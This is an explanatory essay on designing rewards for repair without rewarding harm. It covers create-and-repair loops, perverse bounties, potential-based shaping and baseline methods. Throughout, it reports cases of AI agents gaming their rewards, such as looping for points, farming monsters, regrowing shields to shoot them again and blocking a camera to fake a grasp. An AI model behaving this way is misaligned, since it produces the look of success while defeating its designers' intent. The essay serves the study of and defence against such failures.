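# Specifying rewards for remedying harms without rewarding causing them

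## Why paying for repairs can pay for damage

If a system's score goes up each time it fixes a problem, the system can raise its score further by causing problems and fixing those too. Russell and Norvig (1995) described this fault in a footnote to their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*. In the main text, they offer the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift as a plausible measure of a vacuuming agent's success. In the footnote, they warn that "some clever agent is bound to bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and score well. They add that the designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

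This fault keeps recurring largely because acts of repair are easy to count, while the state of a floor, a forest or a patient has to be inspected, and inspection can also go wrong. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems, describes a hypothetical robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and so closes its eyes. If the robot earns reward for cleaning messes instead, it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward". *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) applies the same example to evolutionary methods, in which candidate programs compete on a fitness score, so the problem is not limited to one way of training.

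### A robot, two messes and six steps

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors. The agents discussed here choose actions to get as much total reward as they can over time, where reward is a number. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Designers often make later reward count for less by multiplying it by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. Rewards of r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on then add up to r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and setting γ to 1 removes the discount.

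Take a cleaning robot that has six steps to spend in a room with two messes. At each step it can clean one mess, spill one, or wait. It earns +1 for each mess it cleans and nothing for anything else. Without a discount, three of the possible courses of action come out like this:

| Actions | Total reward | Messes in the room after each step |
|---|---|---|
| clean, clean, wait, wait, wait, wait | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
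| clean, clean, spill, clean, spill, clean | 4 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| spill, spill, clean, clean, clean, clean | 4 | 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |

All three rows end with the same clean room. The designer intended the top row, but the other two earn twice the reward. The middle row contains a create-and-repair loop, in which the robot causes a harm and then collects the reward for repairing it. The robot can earn at most four points in six steps, because each extra cleaning requires a spill first. In a hundred steps, it could earn 51 points, 49 of them from cleaning up messes it made.

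Discounting shrinks the gap but doesn't close it. At γ = 0.9, the honest course earns 1.9 and the loop in the middle row earns about 3.22, and the loop stays ahead for any γ above zero. Discounting does change the order of work, because the bottom row delays all the cleaning and so now earns less than the middle row. The robot therefore cleans the genuine messes first and makes its own when they run out.

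Testing can miss this fault because it appears when the job is nearly done. If the same robot is in a room with six messes, its best course is to clean six times, since any spill would waste a step. A designer who ran trials only in dirty rooms would see no fault.

None of this requires malice or even a plan. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is named for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, an agent steering a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The agent had no harm to repair, but its incentive was the same as the robot's, because a small reward that can be collected repeatedly adds up to more than the reward for doing the job the designer cared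 about.

Spilling and cleaning cost the robot nothing, and in most real settings both would. Suppose a repair pays b and costs c, causing the harm costs h, and k steps pass between the two. Seen from the start, the loop turns a profit when

γᵏ(b − c) > h.

So a loop is attractive when harm is easy to cause and quick to repair. Raising b is the obvious way to get more repairs done, but it also makes the loop more attractive.

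### Rats in Hanoi and cobras in India

A perverse bounty is a payment for removing something bad that makes it profitable to produce more of it. The French colonial government of Hanoi created one in 1902. Brown rats were living free of predators in the new sewers under the French quarter, and plague was spreading from southern China. Researchers had recently traced the spread of plague to rat fleas, so the city paid about a penny for each dead rat. It asked only for the tail, because officials did not want thousands of carcasses at city hall.

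The historian Michael Vann found the episode by accident when he called up a file on the destruction of animals in the city at the colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence (Gilbert 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*). It contained about a hundred sheets of daily kill totals from the spring and early summer of 1902. Vann read some of them out on the radio programme Freakonomics, including 7,442 rats on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails on the edge of the city, and then found villages that were farming them. The farmers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed, according to Vann's account to Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*. Smugglers also brought in rats and other rodents from all over Tonkin, the region around the city.

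The kill sheets alone prove nothing about farming. They came without explanation, and Vann spent years fitting them together with memoirs, medical records and papers in other archives. His accounts also leave it unclear who killed the rats in the large totals. In the Freakonomics version, the city's hired catchers had already passed 20,000 a day before the bounty began, while the version he gave Franceschini ties the large numbers of dead rats to the bounty. The totals therefore cannot show how much of the killing was fraudulent. The case for farming rests on what French health officials discovered and recorded about their own scheme. They had little reason to invent it, so this is a solid example of people exploiting a perverse bounty.

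In the better-known story, a British administration in Delhi supposedly paid for dead cobras, and residents bred them for the money. When the payments stopped, the breeders released their cobras, leaving the city with more snakes than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this tale in 2001. Le Breton (2024), in *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze*, found little evidence for the story. The columnist Bibek Debroy, in The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019), had seen nothing to suggest that it happened, but he accepted the Hanoi story.

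The fullest investigation is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society is a conservation group with a cause to defend, but it quotes dated documents. Its account begins in Madras, where the government paid two annas for each venomous snake from 1872, spent £15,728 within a year, and in May 1873 cut the reward to one anna and limited it to cobras. That autumn a newspaper reported that "it was alleged" that some people bred cobras for the reward, but it discounted the allegation because there was so much uncultivated scrubland that the supply of wild snakes seemed limitless. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its own rewards, arguing that this would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. Ten years later it consulted the Bombay Natural History Society, whose secretary, H. M. Phipson, called breeding in confinement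 "highly improbable". Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution.

The standard example of a perverse bounty has no documented event behind it, though the absence of records does not prove that nobody ever bred a cobra. The objections that contemporaries raised also make economic sense. The newspaper's point about scrubland matches the example of the robot in the room with six messes, where making more work wastes effort while genuine work is plentiful. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office who favoured bounties, wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes would never pay because they take so long to grow, which means k is too large in the inequality above. Rats, by contrast, breed fast and can go on breeding after losing their tails.

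Phipson guessed that the rumour came from people who found snake eggs, kept them until they hatched, and claimed the reward if the young were venomous. Whether that is an abuse depends on the baseline, meaning the state of affairs with which one compares the actual outcome when giving credit or blame. Many of those eggs would have hatched in the wild if left alone, so the countryside had fewer venomous snakes than it would have had without the collectors, and Phipson thought the practice deserved encouragement. A farmed rat, however, would not exist without the farmer, which makes it a self-caused harm, meaning one that would not exist, or would be smaller, without the agent's own earlier action.

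### Why a ban on spilling is not enough

Forbidding the damage solves the problem in the six-step room. Without the spill action, the robot can earn at most 2.

It works because there is only one way to make a mess in the room, and the designer knows what it is. Hanoi's officials faced at least three ways of earning the bounty without ridding the city of a rat: farming rats, cutting off a rat's tail and letting it go, and importing rats from the countryside. A ban on farms would have left the other two. A robot in a real building could overfill a bin, leave a window open on a windy day, or set a full bucket where people walk, and its designer is unlikely to include all of these in a list of forbidden acts written beforehand.

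Experience with trained agents supports the pessimism. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over. The designer could also require the top face to be above the bottom one, but they note that such conditions are easy to miss, and that a better learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would not. Many of the assumptions that fail concern details nobody thought of. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, reports that most experienced developers expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions, and advises against trusting a new objective even after extensive testing. Rogero (2026) reaches a similar view of current systems in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, writing that agents blocked from cheating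 in one way often look for another, and that preventing every form of cheating is usually not feasible.

*Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* observes that researchers often solve such problems by iteration, watching what goes wrong and rewriting the score, and that failures in simulation may waste little more than time and effort. Patching this way may be enough for a robot in a simulated room, but it is much less reassuring where each round of learning what to forbid involves real damage.

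Forbidding the robot to cause a mess by any means, instead of listing forbidden actions, is not a simple alternative to designing the reward properly. Someone would have to decide which messes the robot caused, and whether those include a mess made by wind blowing through an open window. That decision requires a baseline and an account of cause and effect.

### What a good scheme has to do

The same difficulty faces anyone who pays for repair, whether to a robot, to a factory that earns carbon credits for destroying a waste gas, or to a language model that could seed the errors it later corrects. A good scheme should meet three requirements:

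- It pays for repairing harm that came from elsewhere. With two messes in the room at the start, cleaning them must score above waiting.
- It never makes a create-and-repair loop profitable.
- It still gives the agent reason to repair its own accidents. If the robot knocks over a cup at the third step, mopping up must score above leaving the puddle.

Any one of these is easy to satisfy alone. A scheme that pays nothing at all rules out profitable loops. The conflict is between the second and the third, because a deliberate spill and an accidental one can leave exactly the same puddle. Suppose the room is already clean and two steps remain, and write R for the total reward of a course of action. Preventing profitable loops means that spilling and then cleaning may not beat waiting twice. Encouraging the repair of accidents means that, after a spill, cleaning must beat waiting. Together:

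R(wait, wait) ≥ R(spill, clean) > R(spill, wait).

At +1 per mess cleaned, the three values are 0, 1 and 0, and the first inequality fails. If the designer instead gives no reward for cleaning messes the robot made itself, the values become 0, 0 and 0, and the second inequality fails. The robot then gains nothing by mopping up after an accident, and if mopping takes any effort, it will leave the puddle. So wherever one fixed score ranks whole courses of action, satisfying both inequalities requires the robot to score lower for leaving its own spill on the floor than for never spilling. Rewarding repairs cannot ensure this on its own, however carefully the designer chooses which repairs qualify.

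Researchers and institutions have tried five main ways to avoid rewarding an agent for causing harm it can then repair. The simplest is to reward the state of the room instead of the act of cleaning it, so that a robot loses as much reward for a spill as it regains by cleaning it up. A second is to keep rewarding repairs but credit the robot only with the difference between the actual room and the room as it would have been had the robot not acted. A third removes the causal path from the agent's influence over the amount of harm to its reward, so that it gains nothing from there being more to repair. A fourth keeps the reward for repair but penalizes the agent for harm it causes, by enough that causing harm and then repairing it brings no net gain. The fifth changes how training assigns reward to earlier actions, so that the reward for a repair doesn't reinforce the act that made the repair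 necessary.

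## Rewarding the state of the world instead of the act of repair

The oldest answer, from a footnote in Russell and Norvig, is to score how clean the floor is. Suppose the robot loses one point after each step for every mess in the room and earns nothing for cleaning. In the six-step room with two messes, honest cleaning scores −1, because one mess remains after the first step and none after that. The loop scores −3, because each of its two spills adds a mess for one step. A robot that spills twice before it starts cleaning does worst, at −13. Honest cleaning beats the loop at any discount factor above zero.

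This meets all three requirements for a good scheme. Cleaning the two original messes beats waiting, which scores −12. In a clean room with two steps left, waiting twice scores 0, spilling and then cleaning scores −1, and spilling and then leaving the puddle scores −2. So the robot has a reason to avoid spills and to mop up any it makes by accident.

If the reward depends on how clean the room is, nobody has to work out who made which mess. Mess that blows in through a window lowers the robot's score as much as mess it tips out of a bucket, so the designer needs no list of forbidden acts and no theory of cause and effect. If Hanoi's officials had paid their rat catchers according to how few rats lived in the sewers, the catchers would have earned nothing by farming rats. Scoring the state also rewards prevention. A robot that shuts the window before the wind rises keeps its points, whereas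 a robot rewarded for each cleaning would lose chances to score by shutting it.

Designers still have reasons to reward something other than the state of the world. The state can be hard to inspect, and rewarding only the final outcome may teach an agent nothing. *AI Finds A Way* explains that winning the dungeon game NetHack is easy to detect but so rare that rewarding it alone gives an agent no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also rises for killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly. Rewarding progress makes such tasks learnable, but it again lets an agent earn reward by causing setbacks and repairing them, unless the designer also subtracts reward when progress is lost.

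### Charging for losses at the same rate as gains

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to guide a learner. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when a designer can do this without changing which policy is best. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975.

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a discount factor γ and a reward R. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which gives each state a score. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds to R the amount

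F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Whatever Φ the designer picks, every policy that is optimal with F added is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The reason is that the payments collapse when added up. Over n steps, the discounted total of F is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The sum adds and subtracts Φ once for every state in between, so only the terms for the two ends remain. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares F to a conservative force such as gravity, where a hiker who walks in a circle ends up no higher, whatever the route. The agent doesn't control the starting state. If the process runs forever, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ stays within fixed limits. If the process ends, the theorem assumes a single absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, so the final term is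 the same for every policy. Either way, F adds the same amount to every policy's return.

In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) goes through the proof of the theorem one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Adding F to the reward changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The subtracted term is the same for every action in s, so their ranking stays the same.

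For the robot, let Φ be minus the number of messes, with no discounting. The robot now earns 1 for each mess it cleans and loses 1 for each spill, so its total is the number of messes at the start minus the number at the end. Cleaning the two original messes earns 1 + 1 = 2. If the robot then spills and cleans up twice more, it earns 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1, which is also 2.

| Actions | +1 per cleaning | −1 per mess per step | Fall in the number of messes |
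|---|---|---|---|
| clean, clean, wait, wait, wait, wait | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| clean, clean, spill, clean, spill, clean | 4 | −3 | 2 |
| spill, spill, clean, clean, clean, clean | 4 | −13 | 2 |
| wait six times | 0 | −12 | 0 |

So the loop earns the same as honest cleaning, and small details decide which the robot prefers. If every spill and every cleaning carries an effort penalty e, honest cleaning earns 2 − 2e and the loop earns 2 − 6e, so any penalty, however small, makes honest cleaning the better option.

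Missed spills have the opposite effect. If the scorer logs spills and cleanings as separate events and misses one spill in ten, each round of the loop earns the robot 0.1 on average, so it will spill on purpose unless it loses at least that much per round in other ways. The designer can avoid this by subtracting successive readings of one gauge instead of logging events. If the gauge misses a puddle at first, either the puddle shows up in a later reading and the robot loses a point, or it never shows up and cleaning it earns nothing. The total depends only on the first and last readings, just as it would with true states, so errors in between cancel out.

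A similar gap can open when the penalty for a mess changes over time. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the classical guarantee covers a potential that stays the same over time, while in current systems feedback shifts and predictive models improve during training. Suppose the penalty for a mess is 1 when the robot spills it and 1.5 by the time the robot cleans it up. Scoring each event at the current value gives the robot a net reward of 0.5. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe a version of F that avoids this by scoring the old state at its old value and the new state at its new one. The robot then loses 0.5 when the penalty rises while the puddle is still on the floor, so the net reward for spilling and cleaning up is zero again.

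### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates in full. If no Φ gives F the form above, then for some transition probabilities and some reward R, no policy that is optimal with F added is optimal without it. So a designer who wants a guarantee that holds for all transition probabilities and rewards must use this form.

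Ng and colleagues allow that other forms of reward may be safe if the designer can make further assumptions about the process. In a room where nothing can make a new mess, and without discounting, a reward of +1 per cleaning is the same as a reward equal to the fall in the number of messes. The two differ only when somebody spills something, because the first gives 0 and the second gives −1. Rewarding each cleaning is therefore a potential-based reward without the penalty for spills, and its safety depends on the designer being right that spills cannot happen.

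Jenner and colleagues proved that even if the designer knows certain moves are impossible, F must still have the potential form under a fairly weak condition. The condition is that wherever two different next states are possible, there are separate actions that could lead to them. This partial knowledge therefore gives no extra freedom to a designer who can't rule out that the agent has some control over where it ends up.

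### Why potential-based reward gives no reason to repair

Under the theorem, F can never change which policy is best, so it can't make an agent repair anything it had no reason to repair already.

If the robot stays in the two-mess room forever, with γ = 0.9 and F as its only reward, the final term vanishes and the discounted total is −Φ(s₀) = 2 for every policy. A robot that cleans both messes straight away earns 1.1 and then 1, for a total of 1.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. A robot that never moves earns 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 at every step, for a total of 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.

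In the six-step room, cleaning earned more than waiting only because the run stopped and the room's state at that moment counted. The theorem doesn't cover that case because, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, it applies to processes that go on forever or have an absorbing state. If the designer gave every finished run the same closing score, as an absorbing state does, cleaning would no longer earn more than waiting in the six-step room either.

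Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, reached much the same conclusion by studying how agents learn. Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of Q for each action in each state and correct it with experience. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives F with one that doesn't, but whose estimates start higher by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical corrections, and under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions they behave identically. F therefore works like a set of initial estimates. It can send the robot to the dirty corners sooner, but the incentive to clean them has to come from R, such as the penalty of one point per mess per step.

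A designer who wants the payments for change to supply the motive can simply leave γ out of F. With the agent still discounting later reward, the total over an endless run becomes

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

Apart from the constant at the front, this is the state score multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, the robot that cleans both messes immediately earns 1.9, the robot that never moves earns 0, and each spill loses more reward than the later cleaning earns. So F should include γ if the aim is to speed up learning towards some other goal, but not if rewarding change is itself the goal.

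### A bicycle and a shield

Some of the best-known failures in reward shaping come from rewarding gains without punishing losses. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It received reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

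Klassen's slides give a small numerical version. Each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward therefore earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the rider can earn 1 point per round indefinitely by going back and forth. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each state toward the goal, a move back loses 4 points and each round loses 2, the same as with no bonus.

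Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the far corner and a bonus for each move right or down. Over 50 runs of 100 attempts each, the agent with the bonus got worse as training went on, because it had found a cycle of moves that kept earning it. The same bonus, converted automatically into potential form, made learning faster than with no bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* reports that Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the original bonus causes a problem than that the conversion fixes it.

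A closer parallel to repair comes from the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. The default reward included points for damage dealt to the enemy. Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that grow back if they aren't attacked for a while. In *AI Finds A Way*, Samvelyan recalls that the agents learned to repeatedly let the enemy's shields recover and shoot them down again, when they could have finished the enemy off.

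Suppose a shield is worth 50 points and recovers after each attack. Agents that shoot it down three times earn 150 points, although the enemy is no weaker after the third time than after the first. If the designers had instead rewarded changes in a potential equal to the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields, the agents would have lost 50 points each time the shield recovered and gained 50 for shooting it down again.

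Samvelyan gives no figures, so we can't tell how much of the reward came from the cycle. But he helped design the benchmark and is reporting first-hand, and the published reward makes the behaviour easy to understand. The agents didn't cause the recovery in any ordinary sense. They held their fire and the shields grew back on their own, so a rule against *causing* problems might well have missed it. A penalty for all lost progress, whatever the cause, would have applied here.

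The benchmark also offers a reward for the outcome alone, +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Jakob Foerster, another of its designers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that in the first experiments without shaping, the agents ran outside the area in which the simulator let them control their units, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. Rewarding only the outcome removes the incentive for loops, but an agent may still reach the outcome in a way that nobody wanted.

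### Objections to scoring the state

A reward based on the state of the world depends on measuring that state accurately, and it gives the agent a reason to interfere with the measurement. *AI Finds A Way* recounts an experiment in which people watched a robot claw through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so the claw only seemed to be holding it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

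Paying for repairs also requires inspection, because somebody has to check that the mess was real and is now gone. Hanoi's officials skipped that check by accepting rat tails as proof. A state score doesn't need constant inspection. If an inspector looks in at each step with a probability of one in ten and deducts ten points for each mess, the average scores for honest cleaning and for the loop are still −1 and −3. This works only if the robot can't predict the visits or hide its messes from the inspector. Where hiding a mess is easier than cleaning it, I expect the robot to hide messes under a state score and to make them under payment per repair, so it matters a great deal how well people can search a room.

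The score can be wrong even when the reading of the room is accurate. If the score counts messes, the robot can gain a point by pushing two puddles together. If it ignores stains, a carpet that the robot has soaked and mopped counts as good as new. Rewarding changes in the score at least limits the effect of such mistakes. The intermediate terms in the sum cancel for any Φ, however badly chosen, so a robot that keeps returning the room to the same score earns nothing by doing so. Without discounting, it can earn at most 2 in the two-mess room, however long it runs. A penalty at every step has no such limit, because the robot benefits from a wrongly valued state for as long as that state lasts. Where F only supplements a sound R, a poor choice of Φ does not change the optimal policy, though Wiewiora warns that it can slow learning.

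Some designers want to reward repair for its own sake. Someone training a maintenance robot may want it to look for faults, and may dislike a score that stays negative in a filthy building however hard the robot works. A state score partly addresses this concern because it credits repair in proportion to the harm removed. In the six-step room, cleaning a mess at the first step saves 6 points, and cleaning it at the last step saves 1.

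A designer can also reward repair itself, as long as the bonus is smaller than the smallest penalty the robot could incur by making a mess and cleaning it up. If the robot loses 1 per mess per step and earns b for each cleaning, honest cleaning scores 2b − 1 and the loop scores 4b − 3. Honest cleaning scores higher as long as b is below 1, the penalty for leaving a puddle for one step. The limit depends on how quickly the robot can undo its own damage. If it could spill and mop up within a tenth of a step, and the penalty covered only that tenth, any bonus above 0.1 would make the loop worthwhile again.

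The last difficulty is that other people's actions also change the agent's score. Often this doesn't affect its choices. Suppose the score includes a mess in a locked room that the robot can't reach. Over six steps, that mess takes 6 points off every course of action, so honest cleaning scores −7 and the loop −9, and the robot still prefers honest cleaning. Other people's actions matter more when the robot can influence them. It could raise its score by putting up a wet-floor sign, but also by locking everyone out of the building. They also matter when someone uses the score to pay or compare agents, because a good cleaner in a busy canteen will score worse than a lazy one in an empty office. The natural correction is to subtract the messes that would have been there anyway, which requires estimating what the room would have looked like without the robot.

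## Measuring a repair against what would have happened without the agent

Suppose diners in a busy canteen make two messes at every step, and the robot there can clean only one of them. Each robot loses one point per mess per step, so after six steps the canteen has six messes and its robot has scored −21. A robot in a quiet office ignores the single mess there and scores −6. With no cleaning, the canteen would have scored −42 and the office still −6. If the designer subtracts these no-cleaning scores from the robots' actual scores, the canteen robot gets credit for 21 points and the office robot for none, which reflects their work much better than the raw scores do.

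### The group's score with and without one member

Engineers who train teams of agents arrived at this kind of credit for a different reason. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, write G for the score of a whole group and z for the moves of all its members. They reward agent i with

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ),

where z₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's moves and cᵢ is a fixed move put in place of agent i's own. If cᵢ means doing nothing, the second term is the group's score with agent i absent. They call this the Wonderful Life Utility, and it is now usually known as a difference reward.

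Agent i's move does not appear in the second term, so the agent cannot change that term. Any move by the agent that raises Dᵢ therefore raises G by the same amount. Tumer and Wolpert call a reward scheme with this alignment "factored", and this one is factored whichever fixed move the designer picks for cᵢ. The guarantee covers only the group's total, and *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* points out that an agent in a factored system can still lower other agents' payoffs.

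Rewarding every agent with the full group score G is also factored, but in a large group each agent struggles to tell what its own move contributed. Subtracting the second term removes much of that noise. In one experiment, 100 agents each decided whether to include a faulty measuring device in a set whose errors should average out to nearly zero. Agents rewarded with the group score had difficulty learning within 200 steps. A variant that subtracts the score for the agent's average move performed best. With 1,000 agents, it beat a simple search by up to a factor of twenty.

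The choice of cᵢ affects how quickly agents learn. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer had 60 agents choose which nights to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when full. Replacing the agent's own week with an average one worked well in all six versions of the problem, but replacing it with a visit every night worked badly when agents went out on only a few nights.

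A repair comes after the harm, so the reward has to cover sequences of moves. *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) extended the method to agents that collect tokens on a grid over many steps, and these agents clearly outperformed agents rewarded with the group score. The paper also notes that the method resembles Vickrey tolls in economics, which charge each road user for the delay they cause others.

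The reward for a repair depends heavily on what the second term leaves out. In Wolpert and Tumer's definition, the designer replaces everything that the agent's choice affects, including the later moves of others. In the bar experiments, they replaced only the agent's own moves, as an approximation. Suppose the robot jostles a diner in a clean room at step 1, the diner drops a tray at step 2, and the robot cleans up at step 3, so the mess lasts for one step. If the designer removes the robot's moves but keeps the dropped tray, the mess lasts for five steps in the comparison, and the robot earns 4. If the designer removes the tray too, the robot loses 1. The approximation would therefore bring back the create-and-repair loop whenever the robot can get somebody else to do the damage.

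### Three baselines

Most of the precise work on baselines comes from research on side effects, meaning damage an agent does while carrying out some other task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) sets out three choices of baseline. Here sₜ is the actual state after step t, and s′ₜ is the state the designer compares it with.

- The starting-state baseline is s′ₜ = s₀, the state in which the agent began.
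- The inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽⁰⁾, the state at step t if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is s′ₜ = sₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, the state at step t if the agent had acted as it did up to step t − 1 and then done nothing at step t.

To reward repairs, the designer needs a signed comparison, which adds reward when the actual state is better than the baseline and subtracts it when the actual state is worse. If m(s) is the number of messes in state s, the robot receives a reward of m(s′ₜ) − m(sₜ) at each step, where s′ₜ is the baseline state and sₜ is the actual state.

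In the six-step room with two messes, the inaction baseline has two messes throughout. Honest cleaning leaves 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0 messes, so the robot earns 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11. The loop leaves 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9. Waiting earns 0. Each total is 12 more than the state score for the same actions. Adding a constant doesn't change the robot's choices, so the inaction baseline, like a state score, discourages the loop but rewards the robot for locking everybody out of the building.

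Under the stepwise baseline, the robot earns 1 for cleaning a mess and loses 1 for spilling one. If wind blows a mess in through the window, the mess is in both worlds, so the robot loses nothing for it but still earns 1 for cleaning it up. This looks like what a manager would want, because it penalizes the robot for its own spills and fully rewards it for cleaning up messes it didn't cause. It works as long as the damage appears in the same step as the act that causes it.

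### The loose lid

Suppose the robot cleans the two original messes at steps 1 and 2 and loosens the lid of a bucket at step 3. The bucket leaks at step 5, while the robot is waiting, and the robot mops up at step 6.

Under the stepwise baseline, the first two cleanings earn 1 each. Loosening the lid earns 0, because at step 3 the floor is clean with or without a loose lid. The leak at step 5 also brings no penalty, because the lid is already loose by then and the bucket would have leaked even if the robot had done nothing at that step. Mopping up earns another 1. The robot collects 3, compared with 2 if it leaves the lid alone, and in a longer run it could repeat this indefinitely.

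The same flaw leaves prevention unrewarded. A robot that shuts the window at step 3, before a gust at step 5, gets no credit at either step.

The designer can fix this by simulating forward from each action. At step t, the designer compares two futures. In the first, the robot does nothing from step t onwards. In the second, it takes its actual action at step t and then does nothing. The action's credit is the number of messes in the first future minus the number in the second, added up over the remaining steps. The first cleaning now earns 6, because it removes a mess for six steps, and the second earns 5. Loosening the lid earns −2, because the leak would leave a mess after steps 5 and 6. Mopping up at the last step earns 1. The total is 10, less than the 11 for honest cleaning.

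| Course of action | Inaction baseline | Stepwise, no look-ahead | Stepwise, full look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest cleaning | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| Clean, clean, spill, clean, spill, clean | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Clean, clean, loosen lid, wait, wait, clean | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Wait six times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last columns agree because the two inaction baselines give the same total whenever the score is signed and look-ahead is complete. Let C(t) be the total number of messes, added up over the whole run, if the robot acts as it actually did up to step t and then stops. With full look-ahead, the credit for step t is C(t − 1) − C(t). Over six steps, the terms in between cancel and the credits add up to C(0) − C(6), which is the total for a run without any action minus the total for the actual run. The baselines differ only in when the robot gets the credit.

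If the comparison doesn't look far enough ahead, a robot can again gain reward by causing harm and then repairing it. Krakovna and colleagues note that an earlier method, by Turner and colleagues, compared the two futures at one later moment and ignored anything after it. A robot rewarded that way could gain by loosening lids that leak only after that moment, then mopping up. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps, with weights that shrink by a factor γ per step. If the designer applies that average to messes in an endless run, with γ = 0.9, loosening the lid brings a penalty of γ² = 0.81 and mopping up earns a reward of 1. A robot that discounts its own reward at the same rate still loses overall, because the reward comes three steps after the penalty. A robot that doesn't discount gains 0.19 each time, so its discount rate needs to match the one used in the average.

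### Penalizing every change

Research on side effects usually starts from a different problem. The designer has a reward for the task and wants the agent to leave everything else alone, without having to list everything else. In the formulation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where r is the task reward, d measures how far the actual state is from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. One measure they propose, relative reachability, averages over all states how much harder each one has become to reach. Another, attainable utility, takes a set of arbitrary goals and measures how far the agent's ability to achieve them has changed in either direction. Neither measure requires anyone to decide which states are good.

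This can cause damage when the task is repair. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per cleaning and loses 0.6 per step for each mess by which the room differs from the inaction baseline, in either direction. Cleaning without making new messes scores 2 − 0.6 × 11 = −4.6, because a clean floor counts as a lasting deviation. Waiting scores 0. The highest score, 3 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.2, comes from alternating between cleaning a mess and spilling one, so a penalty meant to prevent damage gives the robot a reason to put the dirt back.

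Suppose instead that the designer penalizes only changes for the worse. Then honest cleaning scores 2, but the loop of spilling and cleaning scores 4, because the room never has more than the two messes in the baseline. A stepwise baseline works better because it penalizes each spill relative to the room's state just before it. The loop gains no extra reward once that penalty is at least 1.

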